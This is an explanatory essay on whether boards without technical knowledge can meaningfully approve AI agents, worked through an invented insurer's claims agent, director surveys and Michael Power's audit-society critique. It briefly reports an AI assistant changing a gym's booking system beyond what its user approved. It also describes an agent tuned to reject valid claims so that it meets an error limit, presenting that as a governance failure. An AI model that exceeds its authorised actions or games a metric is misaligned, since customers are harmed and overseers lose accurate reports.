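# Can boards without technical knowledge meaningfully approve AI agents?

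## What a board approves, and what would make its approval meaningful

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee a company. Most directors of a large company work part-time. They meet a few times a year, read papers that executives have prepared, and vote on the strategy, the budget, big acquisitions and the choice of chief executive. Recently, these papers have begun to include proposals for AI agents, which carry out work themselves, including moving money or altering records.

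In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of about 600 directors of US public companies said their board needs stronger AI skills to oversee effectively. A lay director is a board member who lacks the technical knowledge to evaluate an AI agent directly. A board with a majority of lay directors may still have to approve an agent on the record, and that recorded approval is a sign-off.

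People disagree about what a board's sign-off is worth. Some regard it as mostly ritual, in the accounting scholar Michael Power's sense of checking that produces comfort whether or not it detects problems. Others think lay directors can govern agents well by setting limits on them. Some want technical experts on the board, while others want the board to rely on an independent opinion from outside the company. They often make different assumptions about what the board is approving and what a good approval would achieve.

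### What an AI agent is, and where its risk comes from

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools. A chatbot can draft a letter to a customer for an employee to send, while an agent with the goal of settling the customer's claim might look up the policy, compare it with the repair estimate and send the money. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's information and media regulator, says there is no agreed definition of an agent, but that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

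From here on, the example is an invented insurer that sells home and motor cover. Its claims agent reads each new claim and the supporting documents, checks them against the policy, and pays claims of up to $5,000 without human review. It makes about 600 such payments a day. Larger claims go to a human handler. Real insurers are moving in this direction. In late 2025, Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees, and found that many were already trialling or introducing AI for claims triage, among other things (APRA, 2026). Triage means sorting claims, whereas the invented insurer's agent also pays them.

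The agent's central part is a language model, which does the reading and planning. IMDA also lists the agent's written instructions, its memory, the tools through which it acts, the protocols it uses to communicate with those tools and with other agents, the controls that restrict it and the logs that record what it did. Directors who ask about AI risk tend to ask about the model, including which one it is, how accurate it is and whether it makes things up. Risk also depends on two properties of the whole agent. Its action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is how far it can choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved.

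If the insurer's agent could read claim files but had no access to the payment system, a misread repair estimate would produce a bad recommendation, which a handler might catch. With permission to pay, the agent would make a wrong payment instead. At 600 payments a day of at most $5,000 each, it could pay out up to $3 million a day. Whether the company can undo an action matters too. It can reopen a wrongly rejected claim if the customer complains, but it usually can't recover money paid to a fraudster.

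IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve the significant steps while working alongside the agent, approve only critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, or only observe and audit afterwards. The insurer's agent fits the third description for large claims and the fourth for small ones. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) explains to directors the shorthand auditors use for the difference. A human "in the loop" approves before the agent acts, while a human "on the loop" watches for exceptions and steps in.

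A deployment means putting an agent to work with particular permissions, data and people responsible for it, and any of these can change the week after the board votes. The vendor may replace the underlying model. A manager may raise the cap to $10,000 to clear a backlog after a storm, or rewrite an instruction so that the agent asks for fewer documents. Someone in IT may connect the agent to another database. After all these changes, the agent has the same name and the minutes still record that the board approved it.

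The latest version of the Singapore framework added advice on managing changes because even small ones can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems. In Australia, APRA found weak change management and weak monitoring after launch. It also found little evidence of contract terms covering suppliers' model updates, and it found companies relying on checks made at a single point in time for systems that adapt and degrade. The insurer makes 54,000 payments in the ninety days between board meetings. By the end of that period, the system may be rather different from the one the board had good reason to approve.

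### Who knows what, and who is supposed to check

Management, meaning the executives who run the company, proposes the agent, builds or buys it, and writes the paper that the board reads. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide for directors, gives management ownership of each model and agent, and the job of defining where a human must approve, review or override. At the insurer, management would be a head of claims who wants the agent, a technology team that runs it and a risk officer who has looked it over.

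Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's controls work. They normally report to the board's audit committee as well as to executives, so that they can criticise their colleagues. They are well placed to test the claims agent on the board's behalf, but APRA observed that many internal audit and risk functions lack the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, especially where agents are involved.

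The outside auditor is an independent accounting firm that gives an opinion on the financial statements, so it examines an agent only as far as the agent affects those statements. KPMG tells audit committees that where AI processes transactions or is used in accounting judgements, the company must update its controls over financial reporting and keep records that will stand up to an external audit. But the insurer's agent could reject valid small claims from thousands of customers long before the sums were large enough to affect the accounts, and a clean audit opinion would be no evidence that valid claims were being paid.

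The audit committee is a group of independent directors who oversee financial reporting, controls and auditors. Britain's corporate governance code, as Grant Thornton's *The Audit Committee Brief* summarises it, asks for independent non-executive directors with recent and relevant financial experience and competence in the company's sector, and keeps the board's chair off the committee. These criteria suit people who will question accountants, but the same brief found dedicated cyber or data expertise on only 7% of boards. *Closing the Transparency Gap*, from CAQ, which represents US public company auditors, says the committee's work now covers emerging risks as well as financial reporting and the external auditor. That work often includes AI. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned AI oversight to a particular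 committee, such as audit or governance. The alternative is a technology committee, which 17% of S&P 500 boards have, according to a figure PwC cites.

The full board usually handles strategy and the most serious risks, and delegates the rest. It is still responsible for what it delegates, so the quality of the reports it receives matters a great deal.

Information asymmetry is the gap between what management knows about a proposal and what the board knows. Some gap is normal and even desirable, since a board that knew as much about operations as its executives would be duplicating their work. The gap seems to be wide for AI. PwC reports that only 18% of directors say they get good or excellent information linking AI outcomes, risks and business performance. The share is 25% for information on AI investments and returns, and 31% for workforce readiness. In Australia, APRA noted boards relying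 too heavily on vendor presentations and summaries, without enough examination of risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), warns of "circular governance", in which the people under oversight dictate its terms.

Management may not understand the agent either. A company that buys an agent may not be able to examine the model, its training data or the subcontractors involved, and APRA found that this limits companies' ability to assess performance and security. The insurer's head of claims could therefore answer every question honestly and still leave the directors misinformed.

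### Three acts that go by the name of approval

"The board approved the claims agent" could describe any of three events.

The directors may have voted on deploying the claims agent itself. They had a paper describing its $5,000 cap and trial results, and they could have rejected it or approved it for motor claims only. Or they may have voted some months earlier on a policy or a set of limits, such as that no agent pays more than $5,000 without a person's approval, every agent has a named owner, and any agent is stopped if its rate of wrong payments exceeds a set figure. Executives then launched the claims agent under that policy, and the directors never considered it individually. Or they may have received a report. A slide listed eleven agents in use, including the claims agent, somebody asked about customer complaints, and the minutes say that the board noted the update. In that last case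 the board was not asked to decide anything, although an executive might later sincerely describe the agent as one the board had seen and was comfortable with.

The evidence on which of these things boards actually do is indirect. There are certainly agents to approve. In November 2026, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, in which over half said their AI can act on its own and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. Figures on boards, however, mostly concern AI in general, and none of those below counts votes on individual agents.

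Indirect evidence suggests that boards rarely vote on individual AI deployments. Only about 11% of boards in the NACD's 2025 survey, which had 211 respondents, had approved an annual budget for AI projects, and a board that doesn't vote on AI spending is unlikely to vote on each agent. Sandlin and colleagues recommend that oversight cover the whole enterprise rather than each department or use separately. PwC proposes that boards receive additional reports on the highest-risk uses, but not that they vote on them. Sharma, however, writes in *From systems of record to systems of trust* that boards are "voting, often blindly" on where machine authority begins. This is an opinion piece that gives no data for the claim, and Sharma may well be using "voting" loosely, without meaning a formal vote on each deployment.

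Limits are probably more common, though it is hard to say how often the board sets them. IBM commissioned a survey in September 2026 of 3,221 executives at companies with at least 1,000 employees in eight European and Middle Eastern countries. *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026) reports that 35% had agents in live operation and 37% said their governance was built to scale with them. When adoption moves faster than governance, 56% keep deploying and rely on set risk limits, while 33% wait.

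An organisation also has to be able to enforce a limit quickly. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use if its costs passed approved limits. That finding concerns spending on AI, and stopping a single misbehaving agent might be quicker. But a three-day delay at the insurer would allow another 1,800 payments.

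Most boards seem to oversee AI by receiving reports, and many do so superficially. In the NACD survey, more than 62% of respondents were setting aside agenda time for AI, but only 21% had audited where the company uses it, and slightly under a quarter had written AI oversight into committee charters. Without such an audit, the insurer's directors might not know there is a claims agent to ask about.

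Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) bases the figure in its title on 772 respondents worldwide. IESE's *More than half of boards of directors have yet to see significant* (2026), which covers 130 companies in 24 countries, reports that 15% of boards address AI challenges at every meeting and 36% do so once a year. The samples and wording differ, but both figures suggest that only a clear minority of boards discuss AI at every meeting.

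Audit committees give a similar account of themselves. In Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, 82% of the close to 250 committee members surveyed called their oversight of AI governance emerging or limited (cited in Cohn, 2026, *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI*). Audit partners, who sit in on many of these committees' meetings, also see a problem, and 57% of them put AI governance among the biggest challenges for audit committees, according to Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026).

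In the IBM survey, 98% of executives said their company had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but they disagreed about who should answer for an agent's bad outcome. The most popular choice, the chief information or technology officer, got 17%. Eight in ten said an AI-related incident had reached the board or top executives within the past year. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) includes agent failures, data exposure, wrong AI-driven decisions and security breaches in this category. Of the companies with incidents, 40% changed their AI governance policies or controls afterwards. Any single figure here deserves caution, because many of these surveys come from firms that sell advice, audits or software to the companies concerned, and respondents are describing their own conduct. But respondents have more reason to flatter their boards than to criticise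 them, so the unflattering answers are more believable.

### When an approval carries information

The standard for a meaningful approval has to apply to the decision at the time it was made, because careful people sometimes approve things that fail and careless people sometimes get lucky. Call a proposal unsound if a competent reviewer with all the facts available at the time would have rejected it, and sound otherwise. A board's approval is informative if the board rejects unsound proposals more often than sound ones. Learning that such a board approved a proposal gives an outsider some reason to think better of the proposal. If the board rejects both kinds equally often, its approval gives the outsider no reason to change their opinion.

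Some notation makes it possible to put a price on this. Let p be the share of proposals that are unsound. Let b be the rate at which the board refuses unsound proposals (b for bad) and g the rate at which it refuses sound ones (g for good). L is the average loss from an unsound proposal that goes ahead, and V the average value of a sound one. An average proposal has a chance p·b of being unsound and refused, which saves L. It has a chance (1 − p)·g of being sound and refused, which forgoes V. Compared with letting everything through, the board's gate is therefore worth

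p·b·L − (1 − p)·g·V

per proposal, before the cost of the gate itself in directors' time, preparation and delay.

Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are unsound, L is $5 million and V is $1 million. A $5 million loss is plausible for the insurer. If 2% of the agent's 600 daily payments were wrong and each wrong payment was at the cap, the company would lose $60,000 a day and reach $5 million in about 83 days, slightly less than the time between quarterly board meetings.

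A board that refuses half the unsound proposals and a tenth of the sound ones stops 5 bad agents, saving $25 million, and blocks 9 good ones, forgoing $9 million. The company gains $16 million overall. Of the 86 proposals the board approves, 5 are unsound, so its vote lowers the unsound share from 10% to 5.8%. A board that refuses a tenth of each kind stops 1 bad agent and blocks 9 good ones, leaving the company $4 million worse off than if the directors had approved everything. Of its 90 approvals, 9 are unsound, so the unsound share stays at 10%. The table adds two more boards.

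| Board | Refuses of unsound (b) | Refuses of sound (g) | Worth per 100 proposals | Unsound share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half the bad ones | 50% | 10% | +$16m | 5.8% |
| Slightly better than chance | 15% | 10% | −$1.5m | 9.5% |
| No better than chance | 10% | 10% | −$4m | 10% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | $0 | 10% |

The second row shows that an informative approval can still lose money. With these figures, the board must be at least 1.8 times as likely to refuse an unsound proposal as a sound one for its review to save as much as it loses by blocking good projects. That ratio is (1 − p)·V divided by p·L, so it falls as unsound proposals become more common or more costly. Here, if more than one in six proposals are unsound, proposals lose money on average, so even a board that refuses at random does better than one that approves everything. The company would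 do better still to refuse every proposal until management submits better ones.

An outsider would learn little about a board's judgment by counting its refusals. The good board in the table rejects 14 of every 100 proposals and the random one rejects 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nine of the good board's 14 refusals are of projects that deserved to go ahead, so its executives could fairly complain that the directors don't understand technology.

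The formula assumes that a board can only accept or reject a proposal, but a board may also demand a lower cap for the claims agent and then approve the better version. The formula also uses averages, while a board might reasonably care more about the one agent that could ruin the company than about the typical case. Nobody has measured p, b or g for boards voting on AI agents, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. The comparison between b and g still applies to real boards. A lay director can add value without understanding the model if something in the process, whether a question, a limit, a colleague or an outside opinion, makes the board more likely to refuse a bad proposal than a good one.

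The test also applies differently to each of the three acts. A vote on one deployment can clearly pass or fail it. When the board sets limits, an executive rejects or redesigns any agent that would break them, and the board's contribution depends on whether unsound agents are more likely than sound ones to fall outside the limits. When the board receives a report, it has no decision to make and so refuses nothing. The report can help only if it leads somebody to stop or change an agent later.

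### The board that never refuses

A board that approves everything may still be useful, because the prospect of facing it may change what people propose. The formula leaves out this effect because it counts only what happens after a proposal reaches the board, and so it gives such a board no value before its costs and negative value after them.

Say the chair of the insurer's audit committee always asks how many wrong payments an agent made in its trial. The head of claims knows this, realises the agent hasn't had a proper trial, and holds the proposal back until it has. Suppose executives across the company do the same and drop 6 of the 10 unsound proposals, avoiding $30 million in losses. They also become a little timid and drop 9 of the 90 sound ones, giving up $9 million. The board then approves all 85 proposals it receives, of which 4.7% are unsound. The company is $21 million better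 off even though the board rejected nothing, a larger gain than from the board in the table that voted down half the unsound proposals.

This kind of deterrence works only under three conditions. First, the sponsor of a weak proposal has to believe that the board might refuse it. Suppose a public refusal would hurt the sponsor four times as much as approval would help. The sponsor would then gain on average by submitting the proposal as long as the chance of refusal was below 20%. Belief in a real chance of refusal is hard to sustain when nobody has seen one in years, though awkward questions in front of colleagues may be punishment enough. Second, the sponsor must expect weak proposals to fare worse than strong ones, because a board known for refusing at random would discourage both equally. Third, the sponsor has to know that the proposal is weak. An executive who has bought an opaque agent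 and believes the vendor's claims will not be deterred.

A board that deters bad proposals and a board that approves whatever it receives can both have minutes that show only approvals, so outsiders will find it nearly impossible to tell them apart. Defenders of a passive board can always say that the real work happened before the meeting, and sometimes they will be right. Better evidence would be drafts that executives withdrew or scaled back before the meeting, along with their recorded reasons. If a company's files include several proposals for claims agents that never reached the board because somebody expected a question they could not answer, deterrence is a fair explanation for the board's perfect approval record. If the files contain no such proposals, it is more likely that approval is a ritual, but this is not certain, since people seldom write down the bad ideas they decide not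 to propose.

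## The view that board sign-off is mostly ritual

The argument that board approvals are mostly ritual comes from the study of accounting, chiefly from Michael Power of the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997), Power tried to explain why Britain and North America had adopted so many new kinds of checking since the early 1980s, such as medical, environmental and teaching audits. He was writing about auditors, but a board that approves an AI agent is in a similar position. Both are asked to assure outsiders that something is in order when they can't examine most of it themselves.

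### From checking the work to checking the system

Power's account starts with political demands for accountability and control, which "live uneasily" with what auditors can do. Company audits have a well-known version of this problem, the expectations gap. Many people who rely on audited accounts expect the auditor to detect fraud or warn of a collapse, and they are often disappointed. In a 1994 chapter, which Josephine Maltby analyses in *There is no such thing as audit society* (2007), Power argued that the gap was useful to both auditors and regulators. Auditors can charge fees that match the high expectations, and regulators can appear to have secured a high level of assurance.

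When auditors can't examine all of the work, they reasonably examine the system that is supposed to control it. The insurer's directors won't reread 54,000 claims a quarter, but they can easily establish that the company has a testing procedure, a named owner for the agent and a log of incidents. A director who concludes from these that the agent is sound is assuming that the procedure would have caught an unsound one, and often nobody has checked that.

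Organisations then adapt to the inspectors. In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power describes how they build control systems and reporting structures so that others can inspect them, and calls this being "made auditable". The insurer's technology team might spend weeks documenting its tests of the claims agent and very little time considering whether they were the right tests.

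In the 1994 chapter, Power argued that the mere fact of an audit reduces anxiety. Outsiders can seldom tell whether an audit succeeded, so they have little reason to stop feeling reassured. When a failure does become public, they tend to ask for more auditing.

According to this argument, board sign-off may have no bearing on whether the agent works, even if executives fill in every form truthfully and directors read the forms carefully. This makes the argument harder to answer than the more cynical complaint that directors are friends of the chief executive, because a company could replace all its directors and still have the problem.

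### Decoupling and colonisation

Power described two ways checking can go wrong. In decoupling, an organisation's formal procedures separate from the work they are supposed to govern. In colonisation, people reshape the work to suit the checkers.

*Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), introduced the idea of decoupling. It argues that many formal structures spread because society takes them as marks of a properly run organisation, whether or not they help with the work. Meyer and Rowan called these shared beliefs myths. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, so organisations decouple the two, keeping the structure while the work carries on separately. In an example close to a board paper, economic analyses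 help to legitimise a company's plans to investors, though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". If a plan fails, managers can point to the analysis as proof that they were prudent.

Laura Spira's *Ceremonies of Governance* (1999) applied similar reasoning to audit committees. Drawing on interviews with participants, Spira treated the meetings as ceremonies that provide comfort and help a company appear legitimate. If that is right, companies that send an AI agent to the audit committee for approval, as many do, are relying on a body that already has a ceremonial role.

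But Meyer and Rowan thought some organisations were more ceremonial than others. Where customers can easily evaluate what an organisation produces, they inspect it, and efficiency often determines success. Ceremony matters more where the technology is ambiguous and the output is hard to appraise, as in schools. An AI agent may combine ambiguous technology with output that is easy to check. Few people can explain why the claims agent reached a particular decision, but an assessor can check whether each payment on its list was right. On Meyer and Rowan's theory, then, approval of this agent need not be ceremonial. Approval of an agent that advised the insurer on strategy would be more likely to be ceremonial, since people might never agree on whether its advice had been good.

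To see how colonisation works, suppose the board has said it will stop the claims agent if more than 2% of its payments are wrong, and the agent is right at the limit, with 12 wrong payments out of 600 a day. The technology team changes the instructions so that the agent rejects the 50 most doubtful of those 600 claims each day. Nine of the 50 are false and 41 are valid. The agent now makes 3 wrong payments out of 550, or about 0.5%, and the board sees a large improvement. But the company is also turning away 41 customers a day with valid claims, or 3,690 over a quarter. The board's limit has changed the agent's work a great deal, and closer attention to the error rate would make matters worse.

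A company can also follow a procedure faithfully without achieving its purpose. Power calls this "means-ends decoupling", a term from the organisation scholars Bromley and Powell, who think it is becoming more common, especially where the goal is vague and its link to the procedure is uncertain. "Responsible AI" is a vague goal. The insurer might complete a full ethics review of every agent on time and still not know whether the reviews made its agents treat customers any better.

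### Risk systems before the financial crisis

Power later made a similar argument about risk management, which is closer to what boards do. In enterprise risk management, a company identifies the risks to its objectives, states how much risk it is willing to bear (its "risk appetite") and designs controls to keep its total risk below that level. If a risk measure goes over its limit, managers bring it back down, much as a thermostat would. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), Power argued that a poor understanding of risk appetite was part of the "intellectual failure" behind the financial crisis, and that the security these systems provide is at worst an illusion.

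*The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a review on the blog Eight to Late that quotes the essay at length, describes how Power thought the illusion worked. Compliance takes a lot of effort, and staff under daily pressure to gather evidence and tick boxes feel that they are dealing with risk while working in a "cognitively comfortable world" of familiar routines. Power called this a defence against anxiety. Imagining what else could go wrong is uncomfortable, and busy people have little time for it.

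Power also objected that these systems assess each part of an organisation separately and miss the connections between them. The insurer could easily have this problem. Its claims agent relies on repair estimates from garages, and some garages may have started using AI to write them. The insurer's fraud team may have cut back its spot checks because it believed the agent would catch false claims. A file about the claims agent could correctly show that every control was working, even though the company was more exposed to fraud than before.

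The financial crisis is weaker support for this view than it may appear. Large banks generally had formal risk systems, partly because regulators expected them, so the failure of some doesn't show how they would have done without those systems. Power recommends an alternative that is still useful to a board, which is to bring together people from different disciplines to follow a decision through to its possible consequences, even though the discussion will be uncomfortable. If the head of claims, the fraud team and a sceptical outsider spent an hour arguing about how the agent might fail, there would be less documentation than a completed risk register provides, but directors would probably learn more.

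### Why the file keeps growing

People inside organisations constantly complain about box-ticking, yet they produce a lot of it. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, acknowledged that critics had found no theory in the original book of how the effects it described persist. The 2019 article offers a theory based on the audit trail, which in bookkeeping is the set of records that lets someone trace a figure in the accounts back to the original transaction.

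In Power's model, staff first create "primary traces", simplified, standard records such as a tick on a checklist or a score on a questionnaire. The organisation then combines these traces into reports, which others sometimes turn into rankings. People resist at first because they know how much the records leave out. As the work becomes routine, they stop rejecting the records and try to improve them. Eventually they treat the records as the facts of performance and extend the method to new areas without being forced to.

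Power illustrates this with a university researcher. A chief executive emails her to say that her work helped him change how his company is managed. Her university then has to report on the external impact of its research. She thinks the exercise is crude, but her dean presses her to use the email as evidence. Her case gets the highest score, people congratulate her, and she finds she enjoys it. She ends up advising colleagues on impact and seeking similar emails.

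Power argues that fear of blame speeds the process up, because people who expect criticism make their records more elaborate from the start. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers companies' internal controls. Companies and their advisers then documented those controls in far more detail than the law required.

AI agents seem well suited to this process. A human handler has to stop work to fill in a form, whereas software can log every step with almost no effort, so the insurer would have at least 54,000 records a quarter. Someone can combine these into a percentage and show it as a green indicator on a slide. Directors who know that they don't understand the agent, and who worry about being blamed for it, are likely to ask for more indicators. The board paper could become much longer without helping them decide whether to approve the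 agent.

The model is still a theory, and Power presents its predictions as hypotheses to test. Power describes the researcher's story as "stylized but not entirely fictional" and doubts that people would lose their critical judgement as completely as the strongest version of the model implies.

### What the insurer's board would receive

Whether an approval is a ritual depends a good deal on the board papers. If a paper would look the same for a sound agent and an unsound one, it can't help directors tell which one they are approving, however carefully they read it.

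Suppose the claims agent accepts doctored repair estimates, so 4% of its payments are wrong, compared with 0.5% for a sound version. The table lists the papers the board might see before or soon after the launch.

| Paper | Would the flaw change it? |
|---|---|
| Business case with forecast savings | No. Paying false claims quickly saves just as much staff time. |
| Policy checklist covering the owner, the $5,000 cap and the privacy review | No. All the entries are true of the flawed agent too. |
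| Risk register with fraud marked "medium, controlled" | Probably not. The rating comes from people who believe the agent works. |
| Vendor's security certificate | No. It covers access to the vendor's systems and not the judging of claims. |
| Trial on past claims, compared with handlers' decisions | Partly. It would reveal only the forgeries that the handlers caught. |
| Dashboard of speed, volume and complaints | Hardly. Fraudsters don't complain about being paid. |
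| Physical inspection of the damage behind 200 randomly chosen claims | Yes. |

Most of these papers have legitimate uses; a privacy review, for instance, may prevent a breach. But a board could receive the first four, discuss them for an hour and approve the agent unanimously, and its approval would carry no information about this flaw.

A lay director can use the inspection, however. If assessors visit 200 of the cars and houses whose claims the agent would have paid in a trial, they should find about one wrong payment for a sound agent and about eight for the flawed one. A board that refused any agent with four or more wrong payments would refuse about 96% of agents with this flaw and only 2% of sound ones. That is far better than any of the boards in the earlier example, and the directors need only know the number of wrong payments. At $200 a visit, the inspections would cost $40,000,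 compared with a possible loss of $5 million.

The ritual view therefore can't rest on the directors' ignorance alone. An expert director who had only the first four papers would know no more about the flaw than a lay director, though the expert might notice sooner what was missing. Power's argument helps explain why the inspection might be missing. The other papers are standard, and a company that left one out might look negligent. But nobody expects an inspection, the head of claims doesn't want to pay for one, and the file looks complete without it.

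The inspection could become a ritual too. If the head of claims knows that four wrong payments is the limit and also chooses the 200 claims, the sample may be mostly easy claims, such as cracked windscreens. Someone with no stake in the launch would have to choose the sample.

### How far the evidence goes

Critics questioned Power's evidence early on. Humphrey and Owen's *Debating the 'Power' of Audit* (2000) was critical of the book but constructive, and Maltby was much harsher. Maltby points out that Power declined to define audit because he thought the idea of audit mattered more than what auditors do. Almost any kind of checking could therefore count as further proof of his theory. Maltby also accuses Power of avoiding evidence, and cites a study of public management in eight countries by Hood and colleagues, which found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically.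 Hood and colleagues called the theory a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", meaning that Power had chosen cases because they showed the effect.

Some audits do find problems. Maltby cites a 1997 audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young that disclosed lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam, even though companies often pay for such audits of themselves. An older example is more relevant to lay directors. In the mid-nineteenth century, the cotton companies of Oldham, in the north of England, had many small shareholders with one vote each. They used shareholders as amateur auditors and relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers published. These auditors had their own money in the business and probably knew the cotton trade well, so they were better placed than the insurer's directors are with an AI agent. But their checking seems to have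 been useful to the people who relied on it, even though they were not professionals.

Maltby's cases show that audits can work, but not how often they do. Power's work has a similar problem. The 2024 chapter lists selection on the dependent variable and a focus on Britain among the book's weaknesses, and offers the audit trail model as an answer. The model explains how empty checking could persist, but it doesn't measure how much checking is empty. To show that board sign-off on AI agents is *mostly* ritual, one would need a fair sample of approvals, including those after which nothing went wrong, and nobody has one. Power's work supports the more modest claim that an empty approval process can last for years without the people in it noticing.

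Power has come to accept that ritual can also have real effects. Much of the early response to Sarbanes-Oxley was box-ticking, but over time it gave internal controls a public visibility that they had lacked. Airline pilots accept their take-off checklist, which pilots usually design, and each tick both guides the work and records it. A sign-off could help the insurer in a similar way by making clear who is responsible. If the head of claims has to sign a statement that the agent is ready, and knows that people will look for that signature first after a failure, he or she may well test the agent more thoroughly, even if no director understands the paper.

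Sign-off could also blur responsibility. Once the board has approved the agent, the head of claims can say the decision was the board's, and the directors can say they relied on the head of claims. Executives in the IBM survey disagreed widely about who should answer for an agent's bad outcome, so the danger is real. A sign-off is more likely to settle who is responsible if it names one executive and states exactly what that person is vouching for.

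### What would count against the view

The ritual view risks explaining any outcome, so it is fair to ask what would count as evidence against it. Its defenders can call an approval a ceremony, a refusal a piece of theatre, and a scandal the cause of further ceremonies. Maltby complains that anyone who disagrees with Power can be accused of gullibility.

On this view, no board can tell good proposals from bad ones. Researchers could test this by giving boards a mix of sound proposals and proposals with planted flaws, as airport authorities test baggage screeners with fake weapons. Suppose that several boards together considered 20 proposals of each kind, and refused 10 of the flawed ones and 2 of the sound ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction less than one time in a hundred. The view would then be wrong about those boards, at least under test conditions. Directors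 who knew about the test would probably be more alert than usual, so similar refusal rates for the two kinds would be especially strong evidence that they can't tell them apart.

Changes that boards make to proposals would also be evidence against the view. If directors at the insurer insisted on physical inspections, the inspections turned up doctored estimates, and the team fixed the agent before launch, then the board's review made a real difference. One such case would show only that this can happen, but a pattern across many companies would seriously weaken the view.

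A company could also run a cheaper test on its own records. It would take the original board papers for agents that it later had to stop because of flaws present at approval, and mix them with the papers for agents that ran well. After removing anything that reveals the outcome, it would ask experienced people who don't know the history to identify which agents had to be stopped. If they do no better than guessing, the directors probably couldn't have either, and the ritual view is right about that company's papers. If they can pick out the bad agents, the papers contained a warning, and the company needs to find out why its board approved those agents anyway.

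## The view that lay boards can govern agents by setting limits

The insurer's directors could decide what the claims agent may do, how much it may lose and who must answer for it, and leave the rest, including whether the agent is sound, to people who understand claims and software. Boards have long governed employees this way. A director who couldn't price a policy can still vote to require a second signature before any underwriter accepts a risk above $10 million.

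*Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide for Australian directors from the law firm MinterEllison, says that boards don't need to master the mechanics of agents but should agree on "bright lines", meaning things no agent may do on its own. Its examples include decisions with serious legal consequences, actions that affect vulnerable people, and irreversible or high-value transactions above a set threshold. KPMG similarly describes the board's role as shifting from monitoring adoption to "governing authority".

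### Proposing and approving as separate jobs

The view has a basis in economics. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how large companies survive when the people who run them bear little of the cost of their own mistakes. They divided decisions into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring and rewarding performance). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argued that organisations whose managers don't own them survive partly because different people handle management and control.

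The insurer's head of claims proposes the agent, the technology team runs it, and the board approves it and checks the results. The head of claims knows which garages inflate their estimates and which kinds of claim tend to go wrong. Fama and Jensen call this specific information, detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. Separating the jobs lets the company use that knowledge without making the head of claims the only judge of their own project. Fama and Jensen cite auditors who apply the same logic when they advise that whoever bills customers should not also record their payments.

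But Fama and Jensen expected inside managers to be the most influential directors, because of their specific information, and outside directors to bring expertise in fields such as capital markets, company law or the relevant technology. Their argument is a good reason to separate approval from execution, but it doesn't show that the people who approve can do without knowledge.

Their account also relies on colleagues watching each other and on rewards, both of which weaken when software does the work. What colleagues notice about each other reaches their superiors. If a human handler kept approving dubious repair estimates, a colleague sitting nearby might mention it, but an agent has no one working beside it. A board also can't cut an agent's bonus, so monitoring can only change what happens through a person whose pay or job depends on the results. This gives the board a practical reason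 to insist that each agent have a named owner, and that the owner be one executive rather than "the technology team".

### What a board can decide without understanding the model

A board can approve a list of actions and require a new decision for anything else. IMDA includes board members among the leaders who may define what a company uses agents for and what data the agents can access. For the claims agent, the list might have five entries: read the claim, read the policy, ask the customer for documents, pay the customer's registered bank account, and pass the claim to a handler.

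A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of barred ones, because nobody can foresee every action that should be barred. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The user had not explicitly approved any of these actions, and few people would have thought to forbid them.

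Permissions can also be risky in combination. An agent that can pay a customer's registered account is fairly safe, and so is one that can update bank details, but an agent that can do both can pay anyone. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, warn that individually authorised actions can combine to create risks that no single system's controls are designed to catch. A director can spot some of these risks by asking what a dishonest employee could do with any two permissions on the list.

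The list above doesn't let the agent reject claims, so the technology team couldn't lower the agent's error rate by having it reject valid ones. Doubtful claims would go to handlers instead, which would take staff time, but the directors can understand that trade-off.

They can also ask which of the agent's actions the company could undo. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which a company might require human approval, so the insurer is fairly permissive in letting small ones through without it. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, was more cautious. It scored each type of request to its IT helpdesk by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve.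 It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

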